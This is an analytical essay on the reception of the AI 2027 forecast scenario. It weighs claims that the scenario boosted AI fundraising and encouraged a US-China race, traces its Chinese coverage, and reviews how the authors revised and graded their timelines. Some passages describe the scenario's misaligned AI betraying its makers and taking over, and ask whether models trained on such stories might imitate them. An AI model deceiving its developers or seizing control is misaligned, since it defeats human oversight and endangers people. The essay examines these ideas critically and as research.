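He argued first that the companies would be "rationalizing" something they already wanted to do. Without AI 2027 they "would point to other things", so he didn't think the scenario made much difference to their fundraising or behaviour. He also argued that the public benefit was well worth the risk, since people who understood where AI was heading might steer away from the danger.

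The first defence can be checked against what the companies were doing before 3 April 2025. In January, Reuters reported that SoftBank was in talks to lead an OpenAI funding round of up to $40 billion at a $300 billion valuation (Pardesi, 2025, *OpenAI close to finalizing $40 billion SoftBank-led funding, Bloomberg News reports*). On 21 January, SoftBank and OpenAI announced Stargate, a plan to build $500 billion of AI infrastructure in the United States. OpenAI announced the completed SoftBank-led round on 31 March, three days before AI 2027 appeared. Fortune (2025), citing PitchBook's data, reported that the round was the largest on record.

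Company leaders were also talking about AGI before the scenario came out. In February 2025, Altman wrote that systems that "start to point to AGI are coming into view". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had said that AGI could come as early as 2026, earlier than the date in the scenario. On 28 March, Fortune (2025) reported that many researchers saw such claims as marketing spin, and that the claims helped to justify hundreds of billions of dollars of spending. People were therefore already making the same charge against the companies that Marcus made against AI 2027.

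Companies could also already cite an independent-looking text with that date in it. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, had published "Situational Awareness", a long essay arguing that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible.

The payments after April 2025 mostly followed the plan. SoftBank had intended to provide $30 billion and raise $10 billion from others. SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* reports that it paid $7.5 billion in April and $22.5 billion at the second closing, and that other investors provided $11 billion. AI 2027 came out between the promise and the final payment, and the total rose by $1 billion, but the co-investors could have had many reasons for adding it.

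OpenAI's valuation rose about as fast before AI 2027 was published as it did afterwards. It went from $157 billion in October 2024 to $260 billion in March 2025, excluding $40 billion of new investment, a rise of 66 per cent in about six months. With that investment, the March valuation was $300 billion. A sale of employees' shares in October 2025 valued the company at $500 billion, according to an unnamed source cited by Fortune (2025), a rise of 67 per cent, again in about six months. Two intervals can't rule out an effect, but they show no clear acceleration after AI 2027. The $6.6 billion from the October sale went to current and former employees, so OpenAI could not spend it on chips.

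Altman's public remarks after April 2025 didn't escalate steadily either. In the middle of the year he published the dated forecast that disappointed Kokotajlo. In August he told reporters that "smart people get overexcited" in bubbles (Lichtenberg 2025, *‘It’s almost tragic’*). These are a few remarks by one executive, and a fuller comparison would need to cover the other companies and the private meetings where executives ask for money.

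Later investment is harder to judge. In February 2026 SoftBank agreed to put another $30 billion into OpenAI. It paid the first $10 billion on 1 April and borrowed the same amount that day, according to SoftBank's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (First Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026). Gyges had thought it unlikely that OpenAI could raise another $40 billion without showing signs of profit, and SoftBank alone agreed to provide three quarters of that. By then, anyone at SoftBank could have read AI 2027. But in the annual report it issued after the scenario came out, SoftBank said it invested because it believed OpenAI was closest to AGI, the same reason it had given in March 2025.

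The record therefore supports Kokotajlo on the money that mattered most in 2025, because OpenAI had argued for it and secured it before his team published anything. The record doesn't rule out that AI 2027 helped afterwards, since a company may find an argument useful even when it doesn't need one.

One weakness in his reasoning is that AI companies defend racing in the same way, by saying that if they slowed down, a less careful company would build the technology anyway. Kokotajlo included this among the excuses he expected them to make. If it is a poor excuse for a company, he needs to explain why it is a better one for a forecaster. The best answer is that an excuse is easy to replace, whereas a company that slows down really does leave more time, at least until its rivals catch up. That answer holds up well when executives have already decided to cut corners and want something to cite.

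It works less well for fundraising, where investors haven't decided yet and the quality of the argument matters. If AI 2027 was as unusual as Kokotajlo told Lawfare, companies couldn't easily have replaced it with something equally persuasive. Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" was a possible substitute, which weakens this objection, but it was an essay making an argument, while AI 2027 was a story that people finished and passed on.

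His two defences are also in slight tension. He believed that AI 2027 could change how the world thinks about AI and yet hardly affect what investors do. Both can be true if investors had already heard the case for near AGI and the public hadn't. That is a fair description of SoftBank, but it is less obviously true of a pension fund or a wealthy individual who first read about AGI in the newspaper, like everyone else.

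### The outside voice

The most persuasive part of Marcus's charge concerns who made the forecast. An executive has an obvious reason to say AGI is two years away, and researchers were already discounting such statements in March 2025. Kokotajlo, however, had quit OpenAI and criticised it in public. His defenders cited this against Gyges as evidence that he was sincere, but it would also make his forecast valuable to a company selling AI.

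A blog post from the week after launch shows how this can work. christyjestin (2025) wrote that a forecast of AGI in 2027 was something to laugh at and ignore, and had read this one only because Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions had turned out so well. The blogger wouldn't have given a company's press release that much attention. One post doesn't show how common this reaction was, and the blogger still doubted the date.

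AI 2027 also had a financial tie to an AI company through Vollmer, who helped manage a fund with a stake in Anthropic. Anthropic stood to gain if investors expected AGI soon. The tie is weak evidence that the forecast was slanted, since Vollmer wasn't one of the forecasters, but an investor weighing the scenario as an independent opinion would want to know about it.

An investor who trusts Kokotajlo on the date also has reason to trust him on the danger, and some investors would reconsider after reading the whole scenario. Others might decide they would rather own part of the technology if it is coming anyway, and a warning about how powerful AI will become can strengthen that feeling. Much depends on how much they read, because the year in the title is much easier to put on a slide than the footnote with Kokotajlo's later median.

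Marcus and Gyges inferred the commercial effect from the companies' interests and the content of the story. A pitch deck that quoted AI 2027, or an investor who said it had changed his mind, would be much better evidence. But companies rarely publish their pitch decks, so the lack of a public example would not disprove the charge. Kokotajlo himself predicted that companies would use the scenario this way, which is a reason to expect that some did, though the funding record makes it doubtful that they raised much more money as a result.

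## The charge that AI 2027 encourages a race with China

Governments can also push AI companies to move faster. In AI 2027, China steals the best American model in February 2027 and keeps developing AI even when the Americans slow down. An official who believes this may decide that his own country has to build superintelligence first and deal with the risks afterwards. Kokotajlo and his co-authors didn't want anyone to draw that conclusion, but the charge is about what readers do with the story, so it could be true regardless of what the authors intended.

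The AI Now Institute, in *The AGI Mythology*, makes a similar charge about talk of AGI in general. It argues that the accepted wisdom about AI makes the technology's current path look inevitable and essential to American dominance, and that companies' claims about AGI skew many debates about its effects on society. This argument fits AI 2027 only partly, because its authors share the companies' belief that AGI is near but think the current path could kill everyone.

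### How the race starts in the story

In AI 2027, the American company OpenBrain starts racing before the Chinese government does. By late 2025, OpenBrain wants to win two arms races, against China and against its American competitors. China's leader commits to the race only in mid-2026. He distrusts software companies and would rather build up manufacturing, but hawks in the Communist Party warn him that he can't ignore the race any longer. By then, export controls and his lack of interest have left China with about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and the Chinese company DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain.

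In AI 2027, China's General Secretary assigns almost half of the country's AI computing power to a group led by DeepCent and sends more than 80 per cent of new chips to a site at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. His spies plan to steal OpenBrain's model weights, but they may manage it only once, because the company will notice and tighten its security. So they have to choose between stealing Agent-1 now and waiting for a better model that they may be unable to steal.

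A close reader of these chapters could conclude that American speed helped push China into the race, and that a company should secure its models before it builds anything more worth stealing. According to Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast, security experts at major AI companies have told him that Chinese intelligence has probably already got into those companies and could take whatever it really wanted. The experts are anonymous and the claim is second-hand, but if they're right, a company that speeds up without improving its security is partly speeding up China.

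Most readers will remember the theft better than the events that led to it. Gyges, the blogger who compared AI 2027 to an OpenAI sales pitch, thought its thriller about China drowned out its message about safety. In the story, Chinese AI always ends up misaligned, while American AI has a chance of being aligned. Gyges argued that this makes wanting safe AI the same as wanting America to win.

A defender of the scenario replied that what matters in the story is whether the first superintelligence is aligned, whoever builds it. In the race ending, America is ahead throughout, but its AI is misaligned too and everyone dies, which is probably the best evidence in the text against reading it as a call to race.

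The slowdown ending gives more support to someone who wants to race. OpenBrain can stop and rebuild its models because it has a lead, and it protects that lead by taking over its American rivals' computing power. A reader could fairly conclude that America needs the biggest possible lead so that it can give up some of it later to work on safety.

### Vance's answer in Rome

JD Vance, the American vice president, is the best-known official to have read AI 2027. The columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo for his New York Times podcast on 15 May 2025, in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. His interview with Vance, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies*, followed six days later, recorded in Rome after the inauguration of Pope Leo XIV. Most of it was about religion and immigration, but the blogger thezvi quoted the part about AI at length in *AI #117*.

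Vance expected AI to change the economy fairly slowly. He said America has more bank tellers today than when the cash machine arrived, and he thought truck drivers might get more sleep and higher wages from AI instead of losing their jobs. He worried more about teenagers growing attached to chatbots, and about a world without cybersecurity in which nobody's bank account is safe. He then said he had "read the paper of the guy that you had on", though he hadn't listened to the podcast.

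Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, and raised the arms race as an obstacle. Vance said he didn't know. He wondered whether China would keep going if America paused, and whether "we find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." He added that the American government wasn't equipped to give the world full moral leadership on AI, and that he hoped the Pope would help.

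Gyges took this answer as proof that AI 2027 had completely failed to make the White House take a pause seriously, arguing that officials who have to choose between a pause and beating China will always choose beating China. Another participant thought the scenario had achieved a great deal. American officials had treated new technologies as contests with China for over a decade, so this participant found it remarkable that the vice president didn't dismiss a pause at once. Thezvi also took the answer as an opening bid, meaning that Vance might agree to pause if it was necessary and China did the same.

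These readings differ over what Vance would have said if he had not read the scenario. He already saw AI as a competition. In February 2025, two months before publication, he told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. AI 2027 didn't give him that view, but there is little sign that it frightened him either. Someone who believed its account of 2027 would hardly expect AI to change the economy slowly, and Douthat, not Vance, raised the idea of a pause.

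Vance also feared a different outcome from the one in AI 2027. He imagined a China that controls its AI and uses it to dominate everyone else. In AI 2027, China's leaders can't control their AI, which betrays them in secret dealings with the American system. A reader who understood the alignment problem might have asked whether China could control what it built. Vance seems to have taken in the rivalry but missed why winning it might not help.

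His remark is also weak evidence that AI 2027 influenced policy, since he didn't cite the scenario in support of any decision. Congressional staffers had played the team's war games, but an afternoon of role-play doesn't show much about what their offices did later. Officials could also come to expect advanced AI soon without reading AI 2027. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in a statement reproduced in the same thezvi newsletter that the EU had drawn up its current budget expecting AI to approach human reasoning around 2050. She now expected that to happen the year after her statement.

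### If America pauses and China doesn't

Scott Alexander answered a version of Vance's question in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He said that most people who discuss halting AI want both countries to stop. Even Pause AI, which he called the most extreme such organisation, mainly asks for an international treaty that China would also have to sign. He expected activists to ask next for outside safety audits and a way to verify where chips are, and guessed that these measures might add another 1 per cent to the burden on companies.

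Alexander's argument suits someone like Vance because he could accept it without giving up the race. But it leaves the idea of a race unchallenged, which is what the critics object to.

Kokotajlo has since gone further, saying in an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argued that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing American progress also slows China's.

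How well this works depends on how much China copies. Suppose, as an invented example, that two thirds of China's progress comes from American work. If America halves its pace, China's falls by a third. An American lead worth six months of progress at the old speed would then shrink by two months a year and last three years. If China copied nothing, the same lead would disappear in a year. By Kokotajlo's argument, slowing down therefore gives time to negotiate, but it doesn't solve Vance's problem if the negotiation fails.

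Some readers accepted that the danger was real and still wanted to go faster. Two days after the Vance interview, Pethokoukis (2025) wrote in *Cold War lessons for an Age of Superintelligence* that he knew of no proven method for aligning an agent smarter than people. But he wanted American companies to keep advancing, with faster permits for data centres and nuclear reactors and federal rules that override state ones. He opposed an indefinite pause before any crisis, and he thought the scenario's slowdown ending would be hard to achieve because countries and companies have strong reasons to keep racing.

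James Pethokoukis, who writes the newsletter "Faster, Please!", already favored faster technological progress, so AI 2027 can't have made him an accelerationist. It may have made him keener on diplomacy, since he urged America and China to start talking immediately about what each expects from AGI. He misunderstood the project when he called it less a forecast than a thought experiment, because its authors give predictive accuracy as their goal.

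Pethokoukis's historical example supports the charge that AI 2027 feeds the race better than anything in the scenario does. He cited a paper by Kyle Balzer on the Cold War strategist James Schlesinger, who thought American analysts had wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders thought as they did. The memory of Pearl Harbor led the United States to build bombers and long-range missiles quickly, to close gaps that turned out to be imaginary. Soviet planners remembered the German invasion of 1941 and had put more of their money into shorter-range weapons.

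AI 2027 could encourage the same mistake. For the scenario's politics, the team asked people in Washington what they expected. China's leaders may be less interested in AGI than the scenario's General Secretary is. In late 2024, the journalist Garrison Lovely looked for evidence that China was racing towards AGI and found no substantive proof. In early 2025, private companies were driving most Chinese AI development, while officials concentrated on practical uses. If the American government prepared for the China that AI 2027 describes, it could provoke the real China into behaving that way.

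### How Chinese readers met the story

The first Chinese articles about AI 2027 appeared within a day of its publication. The most prominent came from the technology outlet Xinzhiyuan ("New Intelligence Era"), which posted it on WeChat. The article then appeared on the financial site Sina Finance and the news site The Paper. Its headline was about a doomsday timetable in which humans become NPCs, the background characters in a video game.

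Xinzhiyuan's version of the timetable runs from the world's most expensive AI in late 2025 to Agent-5 taking power in December 2027. It leaves out every part of the plot that involves China, including DeepCent, the theft of the weights and the tension over Taiwan. The article also moves Agent-2 from January to March 2027 and gives the report's length as 76 pages instead of 71. Other Chinese posts repeated the wrong page count, so their writers were probably copying from one another.

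Three more of the nine Chinese-language items that attracted attention in the first days also left out the rivalry. They included a subtitled extract from a long podcast interview, which stopped before the sections on the race with China and on misalignment, and a light-hearted post on Tencent News, whose author jokingly asked whether China hadn't already woken up to AI, which the scenario predicted for mid-2026. The remaining items included at least some of the geopolitics. One blogger called China "East Big" to get around the censors, and another presented the scenario as science fiction.

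It isn't clear who made the cuts. Writers may have been protecting their accounts, editors or publishers may have stepped in, or officials may have given instructions. The original website stayed accessible in China without special software, which suggests that the censors didn't consider it important. Most of the posts had few viewers or readers, and the only full Chinese translation to surface in those first weeks had 105 views.

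The charge that AI 2027 feeds the race depends on Chinese readers seeing America as a threat, and the Xinzhiyuan version contained no such threat. People who knew the original were more likely to take offence. A thread on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, drew about 155,000 views, and many contributors complained that the story made China the villain. Some suspected an attempt to influence American policy. A few said that China should take Taiwan or be tougher on the United States.

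A few angry comments are weak evidence of the Chinese government's views. Chinese officials who follow AI can read the English original, and their reactions wouldn't appear on Zhihu. Still, the thread shows that a story written to warn Americans about a race can sound hostile to Chinese readers.

### Whether the outcome looks unavoidable

Some retellings of AI 2027 included only one of its two endings. The blogger who wrote "East Big" left out the slowdown ending, while the maker of one Chinese video left out the race ending. Omitting the slowdown ending made the outcome seem inevitable rather than the result of a decision. Saffron Huang and Jessica Dai, the two critics Jasmine Sun mentioned when she introduced her interview with Kokotajlo, thought the complete version also made the outcome seem inevitable.

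Huang, who researches the effects of AI on society at Anthropic, told Dai in a conversation for Reboot that she couldn't see from the story where her own decisions came in. The AI Futures Project could have published the same research as a guide to what drives AI progress and how people might change its direction. A friend of Huang's who worked in AI safety had found the scenario depressing and discouraging.

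They also disliked how much depended on the committee. If two members had changed their votes in October 2027, the outcome would have switched between human survival and extinction. Huang found it bleak that the fate of the universe depended on "two random people". She also complained that the story leaves no room for human choice. The two complaints are compatible, because the story gives the choice to ten committee members and readers can only watch.

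Dai mainly argued that forecasts differ in how much they change what they predict. Bets on the next pope don't influence the cardinals, but forecasts that Hillary Clinton would win in 2016 may have kept some of her supporters at home, though few would admit it. Dai suggested that a forecast does the most good when the natural reaction to it leads towards the outcome its authors want. Someone who is frightened by AI 2027 and writes to a member of Congress would be reacting in the right way.

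By this test AI 2027 does better with some readers than with others. A frightened citizen will probably ask for caution, but a national security official who works on China is more likely to ask for speed, because his job is to stop a rival from getting ahead. Dai saw a similar pattern in the Cold War, when people who assumed the other side wanted to escalate read each of its actions as escalation and responded the same way.

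The AI Futures Project had anticipated part of this. In the footnote that denies mixing prediction with recommendation, the authors mentioned self-fulfilling prophecies and wrote, "We emphatically are not doing this". Huang complained that they had buried this in a footnote. The more serious weakness is that the footnote is about their motives, and a prophecy can be self-fulfilling even if its author doesn't want it to be.

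The second ending is a better reply, because it shows the same people making another choice and surviving. But the race with China, the theft and the handover of research to AI happen in both endings, so a reader may still believe that the race is unavoidable. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Max Harms called the race ending the only realistic path on offer, so the hopeful ending did little to make the outcome look open to him.

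Kokotajlo also answered Huang on Twitter. By her account, he said the team didn't want a self-fulfilling prophecy but didn't expect to influence events that much. He said recommendations and a positive vision would come later, and people would understand them better once they knew where the world was heading by default. He also thought there were "no adults in the room", so a broad public conversation was better than persuading a few powerful people to use their influence behind the scenes.

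Huang thought he probably underrated his influence, and asked why the team hadn't waited and published everything together. Waiting for the recommendations would have delayed the scenario by fifteen months, to July 2026. That would have left only eight months before its date for the superhuman coder, and Vance wouldn't have read it in May 2025.

Dai suggested an easier step, which was to mark the turning points and say what a government or company could have done differently at each one. The authors could have done this in April 2025 without a finished plan. Beside the theft, for example, they could have noted what security the company would have needed and when it would have had to start building it. This would have given readers in government an option for dealing with China other than trying to outrun it.

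### Stories in the training data

Sun had also asked Kokotajlo whether AI models might learn from the story to behave like its villains. She gave the example of Sydney, the personality of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, which she thought might have behaved erratically because it had learned from strange fan fiction about chatbots.

A model in Agent-4's position could plausibly continue the story it had learned in training, and AI 2027 describes part of the mechanism. A model that has learned to predict internet text can play the part of almost any author. Further training gives it a steadier personality, but nobody can look inside the model to check how deep that personality goes.

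Kokotajlo thought such an AI would be unsafe with or without the stories. On jasmi.news, he compared it to a moon rocket with raccoons living in the machinery. He said the engineers should certainly take the raccoons out, but the astronauts still shouldn't get on.

This is a good argument against using a model that isn't ready, and Kokotajlo agreed that companies should remove AI 2027 from their training data. But he also expects companies to use their models whether or not they are ready, and in that case a story that slightly raises the chance of bad behaviour does harm. His reply works best if companies are more cautious than he expects them to be.

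Removing the text is also hard, because even if a company leaves out one website, people have by then summarised the plot in newspapers, forums and several languages. Seven weeks after publication, Pethokoukis asked two chatbots where Anthropic's new model, Claude Opus 4, belonged on the scenario's timeline. ChatGPT placed it around September or October 2025, while Claude placed it in late 2025 or early 2026 and said that Agent-1's abilities closely matched its own.

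Pethokoukis had asked for the comparison, so Claude's answer doesn't show that it saw itself as a character in the story or would act like one. Researchers could test the worry by training two models that differ only in that one never sees stories of AI takeovers, then giving both a chance to deceive their makers. If the two behaved alike, Kokotajlo could stop worrying about the effect of such stories.

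### The bus and the sums

Kokotajlo answered the human version of the self-fulfilling prophecy by comparing the situation to a bus heading for a cliff. He told jasmi.news that he would feel silly telling everyone "we're headed off a cliff, but don't talk about it" out of fear that the driver would accelerate. He thought the best hope was to get the driver to brake. Sun agreed that hiding the information wouldn't remove the danger.

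Silence would be a poor strategy, because the AI race is already under way and people who don't know the danger have no reason to object. But Huang wanted the authors to keep discussing the danger, in a way that showed people how the race could be slowed.

The analogy also has only one bus, while Vance's answer describes two, with each driver afraid that the other will reach something valuable first. A driver who sees only the cliff will brake, but one who also believes there is a prize near the edge may speed up and plan to stop in time. AI 2027 describes both, since the winners in its slowdown ending control the most powerful technology ever built.

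Whether publishing AI 2027 was worth the risk therefore depends on how many people it moved in each direction and how much each change matters. Kokotajlo thought it was, but the authors have given no estimates. To use invented numbers, suppose a slowdown would do the world 10 units of good and a harder race would do it 3 units of harm.

| Extra chance of a slowdown | Expected gain | Extra chance of a harder race | Expected loss | Result |
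|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.20 | 5 points | 0.15 | 0.05 better |
| 2 points | 0.20 | 8 points | 0.24 | 0.04 worse |
| 0.2 points | 0.02 | 0.5 points | 0.015 | 0.005 better |

With these values, publishing does more good than harm if the increase in the chance of a harder race is less than about three and a third times the increase in the chance of a slowdown. If a slowdown becomes 2 points more likely, for example, the chance of a harder race can rise by up to about 6.7 points. Nobody can measure either effect to within several points, so even someone who accepted the values couldn't be sure whether publishing does more good than harm.

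The values are also open to dispute. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez in 2026 that under current conditions AI systems would more likely than not turn on people. If disaster is already likely, a harder race makes things only somewhat worse, and a slowdown is worth a great deal. Someone who puts the danger at 5 per cent has much more to lose from a harder race and less to gain from stopping. So the dispute about publishing is partly the old dispute about how dangerous AI is. Vance might even count a harder race as a benefit, if he thinks it keeps America ahead.

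Kokotajlo's claim that his team makes little difference isn't enough, as the bottom row of the table shows. That row has a tenth of the top row's influence in both directions, and the result is still positive but ten times smaller. With a tenth of the middle row's influence, the result would be a smaller loss. Having little influence would clear the team of blame for a large disaster, but they did more good than harm only if they moved people towards caution more easily than towards speed.

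That is a reasonable belief when the comparison is between the public and the companies, whose leaders already knew the arguments.

Governments don't fit on either side of that comparison. The public can slow AI down only through officials, so Kokotajlo's hope requires that a story can sway them. But those officials can also order a race with China, and in 2025 many of them knew much less about AI than the companies did. If the scenario's passages on alignment can persuade them to slow down, its account of the theft of the weights might persuade them to race.

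After the sequel came out, he told Lawfare that AI 2027 "blew up bigger than expected" and that his team thought it had helped the debate. If he underestimated the scenario's reach, he probably also underestimated its effect on officials, including those who came away wanting to beat China.

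## How the forecast was revised and scored, November 2025 to late 2026

Kokotajlo had expected critics to list his team's mistakes in 2027, but they began in November 2025. That month he wrote on X that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower" than the scenario, and that he now usually gave his timeline as "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". According to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, he had already put his median for AGI at the end of 2029 in August, but the November post was the one people noticed.

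The authors had defended concrete dates by saying that anyone could check them later. Over the next twelve months, the team moved its forecast later, then earlier, and published its own scoring of the predictions.

### "Postponed"

Marcus announced that the scenario had "officially been postponed". He added that Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser, had seen the news and was angry at having been sold "a bill of goods". The wording is Marcus's, so at best it indicates how Krishnan felt.

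Krishnan had some grounds for complaint, given the title. But Kokotajlo's median had moved by only about two years, from 2028 to 2030.

Marcus went much further, writing that the United States had built its "entire national policy (such as it is)" around an idea that nobody had soundly analysed. As far as he could tell, the White House was guided by popular podcasts, which had welcomed AI 2027 and refused to let him reply on air. He said that many of the scenario's talking points had then turned up in Washington. But he named no law, order or budget that depended on the date, and the chip export controls and Vance's Paris speech both came before AI 2027, which counts against his claim. Krishnan's anger, if Marcus described it fairly, suggests that the date had made an impression on someone in the White House, but it doesn't show that policy would have been different without the date.

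Marcus also claimed that Kokotajlo had come to agree that AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade. This was only just correct, since a median in 2030 puts slightly more than half of the probability after the end of 2029. Marcus's own forecast was bolder. He wrote that AGI was not coming in Trump's second term "and never was". That term ends in January 2029, so his forecast can also be checked against a date.

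On 22 November the AI Futures Project added a paragraph to the scenario's introduction saying that "we don't know exactly when AGI will be built" and distinguishing the most likely year from the later median estimates. Most readers had read the scenario seven months earlier, without this paragraph.

### The January headlines

In December the team released a new forecasting model to replace the ones titotal had criticised. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old models had. Much of the difference came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up AI research before it could do all the coding.

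Newspapers reported the revision in the first days of January 2026. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and the Independent, Inc, the Daily Mirror and the Washington Post ran versions of the story. The team's reply, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, identified three kinds of mistake. Some papers implied that the authors had been confident of 2027. Several compared the old most likely year with a new middle estimate, which exaggerated the change. Several attributed dates from Lifland's settings to Kokotajlo, because the model's website showed Lifland's settings by default.

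More errors appeared as other outlets picked up the story. The Hungarian site Qubit's *Nem fejlődik elég gyorsan az AI, halasztani kell a világvégét* (2026) (roughly, "AI isn't developing fast enough, so the end of the world must be postponed") said that AI would be able to develop itself in the early 2030s "at the earliest", which turned the middle of a range into its lower limit. In Romania, Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* ("The end is coming later") correctly relayed the Guardian's remark that 2027 had only been the most likely year, but it dated human extinction in the race ending to the middle of the 2030s instead of the middle of 2030.

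Both articles also reported as news that the new forecast gave no date for human extinction. The new model forecasts AI capabilities and has no variable for human survival.

The team was partly to blame for the confusion over whose dates they were, although a note on the model's page had said that the default settings were Lifland's. The team changed the default to Kokotajlo's settings after the articles appeared.

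Antena 3 quoted Malcolm Murray, an author of the International AI Safety Report, as saying that many people had also lengthened their forecasts over the past year as they saw how uneven AI's abilities were. Opinion then shifted back very quickly, and newspapers were reporting a delay just as many specialists were starting to doubt it. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls that the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and reversed his view within two months.

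### Three milestones, two directions

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) opened with "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his date for an automated coder about a year and a half earlier, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount.

The team changed both the dates and the milestone it put first, so the table is best read one milestone at a time. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would keep even if that meant firing all its human software engineers. The superhuman AI researcher, carried over from AI 2027, is the equivalent for research. The team defines AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually every cognitive task.

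| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI | Around 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| December 2025 to February 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
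| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

These are large changes for nineteen months, though Lifland had made bigger ones before. In 2021 he thought AI on that scale had a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2060, and by April 2025 he had moved that date to 2031.

The August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), moved the dates only slightly and focused more on the method. The December model had relied on METR's task lengths, and nobody could say what length would amount to an automated coder. The team now preferred to track "uplift", how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. Kokotajlo put coding uplift at 2, thought the part above 1 doubled every five months, and expected an automated coder at an uplift of about 20. The part above 1 would then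 have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and points to the spring of 2028.

Brendan Halstead, publishing his own forecast for the first time, thought the model's forecast was overconfident. He lowered its 70 per cent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60 per cent.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also corrected an ambiguity in all the earlier forecasts. The team had implied in its documents that its dates allowed for deliberate slowdowns, such as government intervention. In practice the forecasters hadn't thought much about slowdowns, and some had assumed there would be none. From August on, all the dates assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible.

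This is clearer, but it makes the forecast harder to prove wrong. If companies agree to slow down and no superhuman researcher has appeared by 2029, the forecast won't have been wrong, because its condition wasn't met. By the autumn, such an agreement had become a real possibility. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's chief executive had called for a voluntary slowdown and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had backed him.

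### Sixty-five per cent

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project published its first assessment of the forecast, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. It gave each numerical prediction for 2025 a "pace of progress" score, where 1 means that progress matched the scenario's pace and 0.5 means that it was half as fast.

OpenAI's valuation shows roughly how this works. It was $300 billion when the scenario came out. In the story, the leading company reaches $500 billion two months later, in June 2025, but OpenAI took about six months. Two divided by six gives a pace of about 0.3. For a test score, the pace is the points gained divided by the points predicted. The team had expected the best result on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, to rise from 72 to 85 per cent by the middle of 2025. The best model scored 74.5, a gain of 2.5 points out of the predicted 13, or about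 0.2.

Other predictions were much more accurate. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion by the end of 2025, compared with a predicted $18 billion.

The overall score depends on how the predictions are combined. Seven of the fifteen concerned computing power, which mostly grew on schedule. Counting every prediction equally gives an average of 75 per cent of the forecast pace and a median of 84 per cent. Averaging within each category first, so that computing power counts once, gives between 58 and 66 per cent. The team used the second method and reported "roughly 65%". This was reasonable, because the team was mainly uncertain about how capable a given amount of computing power would make an AI. The choice also lowered the team's own score, which makes the self-assessment somewhat more credible.

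The team had published a graph forecasting how quickly the length of coding tasks AI could complete would grow, but the graph contained an error, so the score depended on which forecast was used. Actual progress was 0.66 times as fast as the published curve predicted, but 1.04 times as fast as predicted by a central run of the model that produced the scenario's dates.

The lowest score, 17 per cent, was for how much AI speeds up AI research. After publication, METR ran a randomised trial in which developers of open-source software took longer over their tasks when they could use AI tools. The AI Futures Project concluded that it had overestimated how much AI was already helping in early 2025. Its new estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025, so a year of growth scored as almost none. A team member explained in the comments on Second Thoughts that the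 score mostly reflected the revised starting point. One reader of the grades suspected that the team was now underestimating the effect, and the project replied that it really wished it had better data.

The team used the grade of 0.65 to revise the scenario's dates. AI 2027 puts the takeoff, from automated coding to superintelligence, between the start and end of 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing both figures by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, so the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The team then moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in computing power and staff.

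The calculation behind the 65 per cent assumes that events are following the scenario, only more slowly. Kokotajlo had offered this as a strength of the method, provided events were roughly on track. But a single percentage can make a departure from the scenario look like a delay. The team judged that the leading American company was zero to two months ahead, much as Harms had predicted, rather than the scenario's three to nine. This is one of the clearest misses in the 2025 chapters, but the 65 per cent leaves it out because the team graded it in words. A reader pointed out that the team hadn't said which company it thought was ahead.

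By August the figure had risen to between 70 and 90 per cent, and Kokotajlo settled on about 75. Part of the rise came from faster progress, but the team had also stopped counting the predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks, which included the poor SWE-bench result, and those for computing power in late 2025. Removing predictions whose dates have passed makes sense for judging the current pace, but it means the two percentages can't be compared directly.

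Kokotajlo found it striking that stretching the scenario gave nearly the same date for an automated coder as the three versions of the model, and this made him more confident. The agreement is a weak reason for confidence, because he had chosen the settings for all three versions, and the update conceded that its authors might have leaned unconsciously towards what they already believed.

### The story's 2026 against the real one

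The 2026 chapters were the last ones the authors trusted, so they are a fairer test than anything later. The judgements below on China and security are the team's own, from August.

| What AI 2027 has happen | When | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes algorithmic progress 50 per cent faster at the leading company | Early 2026 | About right or better, though the estimates vary a lot |
| China's government starts to pool the country's AI researchers and chips | Mid-2026 | No sign of it by August |
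| The best Chinese company is about six months behind | Mid-2026 | Close |
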